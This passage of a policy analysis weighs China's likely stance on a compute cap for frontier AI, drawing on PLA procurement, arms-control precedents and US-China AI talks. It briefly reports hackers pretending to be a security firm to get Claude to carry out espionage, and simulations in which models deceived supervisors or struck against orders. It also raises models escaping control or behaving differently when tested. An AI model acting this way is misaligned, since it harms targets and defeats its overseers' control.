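An army sure of AI's value would probably place fewer, larger orders. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, the three researchers wrote elsewhere that the PLA is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is betting on gradual gains. The PLA could still make many of those gains under a compute cap, because tasks such as recognizing a ship in a radar image do not require a frontier model.

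Other purchases depend more on frontier AI. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, found that PLA units had asked for language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a training ground for cyber operations that could connect to DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the 2025 draft treaty would leave unmonitored, to run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

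The PLA does not seem to be training its own frontier models. The Wire China reports that PLA bodies asked for specific advanced chips 540 times between 2019 and 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia, which has an interest in playing this down, replied that the quantities were tiny compared with the 100,000 or more chips in an advanced AI system. The public documents support Nvidia on the quantities. But McFaul and Bresnick point out that the PLA adopts China's best models after commercial laboratories train them, so it can benefit from a large training run without buying the chips.

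Any cap or exemption for Chinese companies would therefore in effect apply to the PLA too, even if the treaty never mentioned weapons.

### Evidence from cyber operations

The clearest evidence that general-purpose models have military value comes from cyber operations. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected a spying campaign by a group that it believes the Chinese state sponsors. It described the case in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Nobody had trained Claude for espionage, but the hackers got it to help by claiming to be a security firm testing defenses. By Anthropic's account, which the law firm Paul, Weiss summarizes, Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the work by itself, against about 30 targets that included technology companies, banks and government agencies.

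Seven months later Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes how Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Officials in Beijing worried that the United States could use such models against China, according to unnamed sources cited in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. The Chinese security company 360 has since presented a system called Tulongfeng, which OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* treats as a response.

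The value of frontier AI in this one field is now known, though it is still unclear how long that value will last, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair the flaws. For a Chinese government weighing a cap, this raises O, since China would be giving up a tool it now knows to be useful. It also raises S, the security China would gain from American restraint, since American companies build the strongest models of this kind.

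Frontier AI might even do harm in parts of war other than cyber operations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which language models played national decision-makers. Some of the models deceived their supervisors or launched nuclear strikes against orders. Sheng and colleagues fear that officers may not notice a system's mistake in time because they can't see how it reached its answer.

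### The value of being able to leave

An example shows how uncertainty changes the decision. Suppose a new weapon costs 5 to develop and has a 10% chance of being worth 100 and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. A state can develop it now, accept a permanent ban, or accept a limit that it may leave once it knows the weapon's value. A state that waits loses its head start, so a valuable weapon would be worth only 80 to it.

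| Choice | Result if the weapon is worthless (0.9) | Result if it is valuable (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | −5 | 100 − 5 = 95 | 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit it can leave | 0 | 80 − 5 = 75 | 0.1 × 75 = 7.5 |

The state does best under the limit it can leave, because it develops the weapon only if the weapon proves worth having. On average, waiting saves 4.5 in development costs (0.9 × 5) and loses 2 from the missed head start (0.1 × 20), so it beats developing now by 2.5. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value.

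So uncertainty counts heavily against a permanent ban, but it can favor a reversible one when the weapon is unlikely to succeed. If the chance of success were 0.5, developing now would be worth 45 and waiting only 37.5. After Mythos, it would be hard to persuade the PLA that frontier AI is unlikely to succeed in cyber operations.

The argument also assumes that waiting saves money. For frontier AI it may save the PLA very little, because companies pay for the training and hope to recover the money from customers. Suppose the PLA pays only 1 to adapt a finished commercial model. Developing now is then worth 9 and waiting 7.9, so waiting is worse even when success is unlikely. Waiting looks better if development could do serious harm, such as through an accident, but only to a government that takes that risk into account.

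#### Learning the value under the cap

A state gains from waiting only if it can find out what the weapon is worth while it waits. If it learns nothing, it can still leave the agreement and build the weapon without knowing its value, but that would be worth only 3 (0.1 × 80 − 5). Waiting is then better than developing now only if the chance of learning the weapon's value is above about 0.44.

China could learn a good deal under a cap from the PLA's small projects, which show what existing models can do, and from other countries' wars. The United States used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). But experiments with permitted models may not show what a much larger one could do. The world found out what Mythos could do because Anthropic built it, and a strict cap would almost certainly have banned that training run. If China and the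 United States both obeyed such a cap, neither would get that kind of evidence.

Better algorithms might reveal some of what larger models could do, by letting developers reach new abilities with permitted amounts of compute. The value of larger models would also keep changing, so a judgment that they were not worth having could be out of date by the next review. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear weapons developed over decades, whereas AI can advance while diplomats are still negotiating.

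#### A rival that leaves first

Waiting is also dangerous if the United States might break out. Suppose that the weapon is valuable and that China would lose 50 if the United States got it first. If r is the chance of that happening while China waits, the expected value of waiting is 0.1 × [75(1 − r) − 50r], or 7.5 − 12.5r. This is less than 5, the value of developing now, if the risk of an American breakout is more than one in five.

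The risk depends partly on how soon China would notice because, as Daley observes, detection comes too late once someone has copied the finished model. It also depends on how long a lead lasts. If China could catch up within months, waiting would carry little risk. But if the first country to build a model gained a lasting and decisive advantage, as Daley thinks possible, the late starter's weapon would be worth far less than 80. In the example, waiting is no longer the better choice once that value falls below 55. Zhang Xicheng's warning about being half a beat slow implies a low value.

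America's larger stock of chips gives China particular reason to worry. The exit terms in the 2025 draft are so strict that the treaty would be close to a permanent ban for a state that hopes to use the option. Easier terms would make the limit more attractive to Beijing, but they would also let Washington leave quickly, which would raise r.

These calculations all assume that leaders can estimate the probability of success. If they can't, they may try to avoid the mistake they would regret most. Developing a useless weapon loses 5. Compared with developing a valuable weapon now, waiting loses 20 and a permanent ban loses 95. A leader who reasons this way would develop the weapon now, even though waiting has the higher expected value. Zhang Xicheng seems to reason this way, which is natural for an army.

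### Blinding lasers

Governments have occasionally restricted a weapon before anyone knew much about its value in war. In October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol on blinding lasers, which China ratified in 1998. China had a product to lose, because earlier in 1995 the state-owned arms maker Norinco had been offering foreign buyers the ZM-87, a portable laser that the company said could injure eyes two to three kilometers away.

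The protocol bans members from using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Members may still develop, make and keep such lasers, and the protocol provides for no inspections. Lasers that dazzle people temporarily or damage sensors remain legal, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident. A member can leave with a year's notice.

China therefore gave up some exports and one way of using a laser in war, but it kept the technology. Norinco's marketing of the ZM-87 shows that somebody in China thought it was worth selling, but not that the army considered it important. Other armies were losing interest as well, and the United States cancelled its own rifle-mounted laser that autumn. Chinese forces have continued to use lasers in ways that the protocol may well allow. In 2018 the United States complained that Chinese personnel in Djibouti had pointed lasers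 at American aircraft and slightly injured two airmen's eyes. China denied the accusation.

This is a real case of early restraint, and the moral campaign against the weapon, which the Red Cross helped to lead, may have influenced Chinese officials. But the instrumental reading explains it just as easily. China made a modest concession, and it could have returned to lasers fairly quickly if they had proved decisive. A compute cap would stop development, which the laser protocol did not restrict.

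### Autonomous weapons

China has taken a similar approach to weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In April 2018, at talks held under the same convention, it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Its position paper listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- They carry enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
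- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of the conditions or the target.
- They learn from their surroundings and can expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, as the paper seems to intend, the ban would cover almost nothing. A drone swarm that picks its own targets would be legal if an officer could call it back, or if it reliably told soldiers from civilians. Commanders have little use for a weapon that they can't stop and that kills indiscriminately. In a 2022 paper, China kept the same five characteristics to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it wanted to ban, and proposed regulating other autonomous weapons.

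China offered to give up something it probably did not want. Meanwhile, the PLA is seeking ways to control large groups of drones. Sheng and colleagues expect humans to leave the decision loop eventually, though they also call for red lines and ultimate human control. As Mokry notes, the 2025 white paper states that military AI must remain under human control at all times, but a drone swarm with an off switch could arguably meet that standard.

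China chose a narrow definition that let it support a ban in public and keep nearly every option its armed forces were exploring. There is also an innocent explanation for the definition. Governments disagree about what autonomy means, and a broad ban could cover missile defenses that many navies have used for decades. But a government eager to restrain itself could have proposed to ban weapons that met two or three of the five conditions.

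### What the readings predict when value is unknown

On the instrumental reading, we would expect China to favor rules about use over rules about development, define banned weapons narrowly, and insist on being able to withdraw easily. Both precedents fit this pattern, as does the November 2026 understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which concerns how armed forces use AI and not how large a model anyone may train. We would also expect China to accept a short, renewable limit on training much more readily than a permanent one, provided it could quickly detect an American breakout.

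The socialization reading has an advantage here that it lacked in the nuclear cases, because Johnston expected persuasion to work best on new subjects. As long as nobody knows what frontier AI is worth, Chinese officials might still be open to the argument that no country should build it. They are probably becoming less open to it, since Xi has told the PLA to use more AI, and many of its officers and suppliers now have careers or contracts that depend on AI.

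Social influence should also be stronger early on, because a government loses less by renouncing a weapon its army doesn't yet rely on. The laser protocol is consistent with this. But on autonomous weapons, the desire to look responsible has so far produced only a narrow proposal.

China gave up too little in both precedents to show whether it accepts arms limits out of self-interest or conviction. A reversible limit on training could show this if it lasted long enough. Suppose that China joined one and then learned that larger models would give it a major military advantage. If it had joined out of self-interest, it would give notice of withdrawal, unless it feared the United States resuming training more than it valued the advantage. A government that had come to believe nobody should build such models would stay in.

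## What China has said and agreed to on AI

Since 2023, China's government has made proposals on AI, founded an international organization and reached several understandings with the United States. These steps have so far required it to give up very little, but they are the most direct evidence of what China will do about AI, because there is no binding agreement limiting AI for it to accept or reject.

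### An organization for developing countries

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. The organizers also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan there, which is not binding because it is a conference document.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the organization's founding agreement. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more joined soon afterward. In August the members were still deciding who would lead it and how, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

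According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the founding agreement's main aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity. None of the aims Xinhua reports would stop a member from training a model of any size. Xi called the organization a response to the Global South (developing countries). The 2026 conference also came with an offer of 5,000 AI training places for people from those countries, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026).

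China gives up little by hosting such a body and could gain a good deal. Caixin Global (2026) connects the organization to Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. Countries whose engineers learn on Chinese models may also buy Chinese services later. China gains some standing too, because the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing, and Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership.

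In the 1990s, countries without nuclear weapons wanted the nuclear powers to stop testing, so China could win their approval by restraining itself. But the countries joining the new organization mostly want more access to AI. China can win their approval by sharing models and training engineers, and it might lose some of it by agreeing with Washington to keep everyone's models small.

Guterres told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". China has made a similar argument for years. It would find that argument hard to reconcile with the 2025 draft treaty, which gives the first Executive Council seats to the United States and China alone. Concern for its international standing probably helped bring China into the test ban, but the same concern could keep it from joining a compute cap. That would change if developing countries came to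 fear the largest models, or if a cap guaranteed that they could use existing ones.

### AI in the arms control white paper

In the November 2025 white paper, China added AI to its arms control agenda, in a chapter that also covers outer space, cyberspace and technology controls. The earlier papers, from 1995 and 2005, dealt mainly with weapons. The government said that people must always control military AI, called for an international framework on its use, and pointed to its contributions to UN work on the subject. According to Mokry's summary, it also wants governments to reduce risks and prevent proliferation through training in military ethics and security.

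A government would carry out that training by itself, and foreign inspectors would have nothing to count. This is close to China's older preference for declared principles over numerical limits. Mokry reads the paper's language about fairness and the rights of developing countries as an appeal to states that feel shut out of export control groups, but adds that little is known about how those states see it. China may gain less standing this way than its diplomats hope.

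### The dialogue with the United States

The talks with Washington have dealt more directly with dangerous AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026) but did not publish what they discussed.

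Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two sides agreed to set up an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. No limit on models or compute appears in *Urgent* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, or in the American account, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua continued to call it artificial intelligence.

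Berkowitz also notes that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Those details will determine how much sensitive information China would give up. If it has to report only accidents that have already crossed a border, the United States will probably know about them anyway. Reporting that a model had escaped its developers' control inside a Chinese laboratory would reveal much more, including how advanced that laboratory was. In Chow's article, which Chinese security officials can also read, former American officials argue for the talks partly on the ground that Washington could learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

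The fullest Chinese account of the agenda comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state television. In Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对話谈什么* ("What will the November US-China AI dialogue discuss?"), it cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries would take up specific problems in November. It then lists three directions for the talks:

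- Agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control.
- Settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens if it fails to report one.
- Place AI in a wider exchange, in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

The second item goes further than the September agreement because it would add deadlines and some kind of consequence to a promise that currently has neither. China could want this out of self-interest. American companies build the strongest models, so they are likely to have many of the most alarming accidents first, and a reporting duty would let China learn about them. China could therefore receive more information than it gave away, at least while it remained behind.

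By early December there was no public sign that the November round had taken place. *Beijing Daily* (2026) reported that on 8 October a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, would not say when the dialogue would meet or whether senior officials would attend, and referred the question to the responsible department. Bessent told an American audience in November that the dialogue had been established and that the two countries were still setting up the incident channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 24 November Abiri (2026), a commentator for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the meeting as scheduled for that month.

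Abiri thinks the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong. Rules on release would be a real step toward a training limit, though a company could still train any system and use it internally.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and called it one of the trip's major achievements. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) does not mention such an agreement. In its account, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That single sentence comes after passages on trade, drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud, and presents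 Xi's own view rather than a joint decision.

Despite the omission, Xi quite likely said something in Shenzhen that Bessent could fairly call agreement. Chinese accounts of such meetings are short, the principle is already Chinese policy, and Xi had also agreed with President Biden that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent's account is an American description of a conversation, and it cannot be counted as a Chinese commitment until Beijing confirms the wording.

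Bessent's own descriptions also vary. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should be launched without a human. The last version would allow a general to order an attack and let a swarm of drones pick its own targets, which the first would forbid. China would give up almost nothing under the last version, since no army is known to want software that starts wars by itself. The first would rule out the kind of fighting that some writers in *PLA Daily* expect.

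### Compute caps

None of these statements endorses or rejects a compute cap. Yuyuan Tantian's list does not include one, although anyone negotiating a cap based on what models can do would first need a shared definition of a major risk.

Some American specialists doubt that the dialogue could handle a binding limit yet. At a Brookings Institution event in October, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage and replied, "The short answer is no." He thinks the two countries see the risks too differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that they instead exchange methods, such as how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical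 ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would not require either side to accept a binding limit.

China has said nothing about a cap on frontier AI, but this is weak evidence that it opposes one, because the United States is not asking for a cap. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when the two leaders met in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control.

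For the same reason, China's calls for stronger global governance are weak evidence of support. A government can get credit, at little risk, for recommending cooperation that it expects its rival to refuse. China did something similar with its 1982 offer on nuclear reductions, making the terms vaguer as deep cuts became more plausible. If Washington proposed a compute cap, Beijing's reply would be much more informative than anything it has said so far.

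### Fear of losing control

A cap would add much more to China's security (S in the inequality) if its leaders believed that an advanced model could escape human control. They often talk about human control, but the phrase can mean at least three things: that an officer approves each strike, that the Communist Party controls AI companies, or that nobody builds a model able to resist its developers. Only the third concern is a strong reason for a compute cap.

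The third meaning has some official support. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, lists among possible future risks that AI could copy itself, acquire outside resources and try to take control from humans. Yuyuan Tantian, a less authoritative source, also refers to models that escape. On the American side, Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Both governments therefore seem to consider loss of control a legitimate subject for diplomacy.

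That is still far from believing it is likely. The State Council is promoting AI agents and larger computing clusters. Leaders who expected those clusters to produce an uncontrollable model within a few years would presumably be more hesitant. They may think the danger is remote, or that their own engineers can manage it. They could also be worried and build anyway because they expect the Americans to continue. American policy can be read in the same three ways, so China's construction of data centers is not good evidence that its leaders are unafraid.

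#### What the scientists want

Some Chinese scientists have gone much further than their government. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and foreign researchers, including the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. They also asked governments to register training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds.

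Registration is a first step toward a compute cap, because a government has to know about large runs before it can forbid them. But these experts were speaking for themselves. The authorities must at least have tolerated the meeting, since it took place in the capital, but that doesn't mean they would adopt its statement. Scientists can still influence policy later, as the American-trained arms control specialists did in the 1980s and 1990s, if officials ask for their advice on a real proposal.

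#### What the companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and can't do, and set up internal safety teams. The pledges fall somewhere between official policy and private opinion, since a think tank under the industry ministry announced them and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the effort.

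Singer (2025) found in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the text closely resembles commitments that mostly Western companies had made in Seoul seven months earlier, and that some of the wording is identical. Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had signed in Seoul, although the organizers had approached others. Singer sees this as part of a pattern in which China launches its own version of an international idea so that the idea has Chinese roots. In 2023, for example, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement from a British-led summit on AI safety.

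The Seoul commitments center on red lines, which are limits on the danger a company will risk, and on what the company will do if a model reaches one. The Chinese companies left out much of this, the hardest part. Their text puts more weight on protecting data and infrastructure, and has a line about open-source models, where Chinese companies are strong. Singer suggests that the reason was economic, as the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its harsh treatment of technology companies during the pandemic, and red lines might have looked too restrictive.

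The commitments could still become stricter. The same alliance made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for Chinese rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. If red lines entered Chinese law in this way, companies would face a domestic training limit before an international one, and China would give up less by joining a treaty that matched it.

### Suspicion of American motives

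The Chinese government already has an argument it could use against a cap. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that Beijing has portrayed American export controls on chips and model weights, the files that make up a trained model, as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao about an AI supply chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. Mao answered that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles (China News Service, 2026).

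These objections concern export controls and groups that exclude China. They do not show that Chinese officials regard safety itself as an American trick. The Foreign Ministry has called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" toward AI that benefits everyone, which suggests that it does not see the talks as a trap.

However, China could easily attack a compute cap in the same terms, because a cap would also count chips and restrict who may use them. A cap would look especially suspicious if Washington proposed it while keeping its export controls. The argument would be weaker against a cap that China had helped to write, with equal terms for both countries and some relief from the controls. How often Chinese officials used the word "hegemony" in response to an actual proposal would be a fairly good sign of whether they wanted to negotiate or to justify a refusal.

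### What each step cost

The table sets out the main official steps. The last two columns are judgments, and the letters refer to the cost-benefit inequality.

| Step | What China has to do | Likely cost | Likely benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Nothing binding | Almost none | Some standing (R) |
| White paper, November 2025 | Keep humans in control of military AI, as China defines it | Very small loss of military options (O) | Some standing (R) |
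| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Host the headquarters and take part | Staff and money | Standing (R), influence over standards and perhaps sales (K) |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Meet, and warn of serious incidents | Some secrets (V), depending on the reporting rules | Warnings about American accidents (S), better relations (K) |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | By the American account, involve humans in military decisions | Very small if it covers only major operations (O) | Less risk of accidental war (S) |

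The economic cost, E, and the loss of relative position, P, are close to zero in every row. No Chinese company has had to train a smaller model because of anything in the table.

### Shared norms or cheap standing

The instrumental reading is that China wants influence, useful warnings and a good reputation while it keeps building AI. These steps fit that reading because each requires little of China, and it has kept its freedom of action wherever a promise might have become a burden.

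If the socialization reading is right, Chinese scientists, companies and officials are absorbing an international idea of responsible AI development, much as Chinese diplomats learned the routines of the Conference on Disarmament in the 1980s. The borrowed wording in the companies' commitments looks like what Johnston called mimicking. A growing community of specialists works on AI safety, and some of its vocabulary appears in official documents. Shallow early steps are consistent with this reading, because Johnston expected habits to form before beliefs changed.

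Most of the evidence therefore fits both readings, but a few observations fit one better than the other. The scientists' call to register large training runs is hard to explain as a state strategy for easy prestige, because registration would burden Chinese laboratories and the government has not adopted it. The call fits persuasion, though only among experts. The companies' treatment of red lines fits the instrumental reading better. If they had simply been copying a foreign norm, they would probably have copied its central part, but they played down that part, which was also the most likely to burden them.

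China has long said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. After the September summit, a foreign reporter pointed out that the new bilateral dialogue looked more like the American approach, which is limited to safety and warnings between particular countries, and asked whether China was changing its position. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly and repeated that the UN should lead, according to Sputnik's Chinese service (2026). The dialogue and the Shanghai organization are both outside the UN system, so China seems willing to depart from its stated principle when another forum is more useful.

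An interest in learning about American accidents or in smoother trade relations explains the dialogue better than a desire for approval from developing countries, since most of them have no part in it. Social influence could still play a role if Washington is the audience that matters to Xi, because a special dialogue treats China as America's only equal in AI. But this possibility weakens the idea of social influence as much as it supports it, because an analyst who can pick the audience after the fact can explain almost anything.

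The incident channel could eventually provide a better test. Suppose that a Chinese model escapes its developers' control, and that, to use invented numbers, reporting it would do China 5 units of harm through embarrassment and exposed secrets, while hiding it and being found out would do 20. A government that cared only about its image would then hide any accident with less than a one-in-four chance of discovery, because the average harm from hiding it would be below 5. Whatever the true numbers, China would be tempted to hide accidents that were unlikely to be discovered, and it first responded to the CFC-11 evidence by denying it.

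If Beijing promptly reported an accident that outsiders were unlikely to discover, concern for its image could not explain the report. Beijing might have come to believe in the rule, or it might want the United States to keep sending warnings. The second motive would be weaker if Washington had stopped reporting its own accidents, so a Chinese report under those conditions would be the strongest evidence the channel could provide that Beijing had been persuaded.
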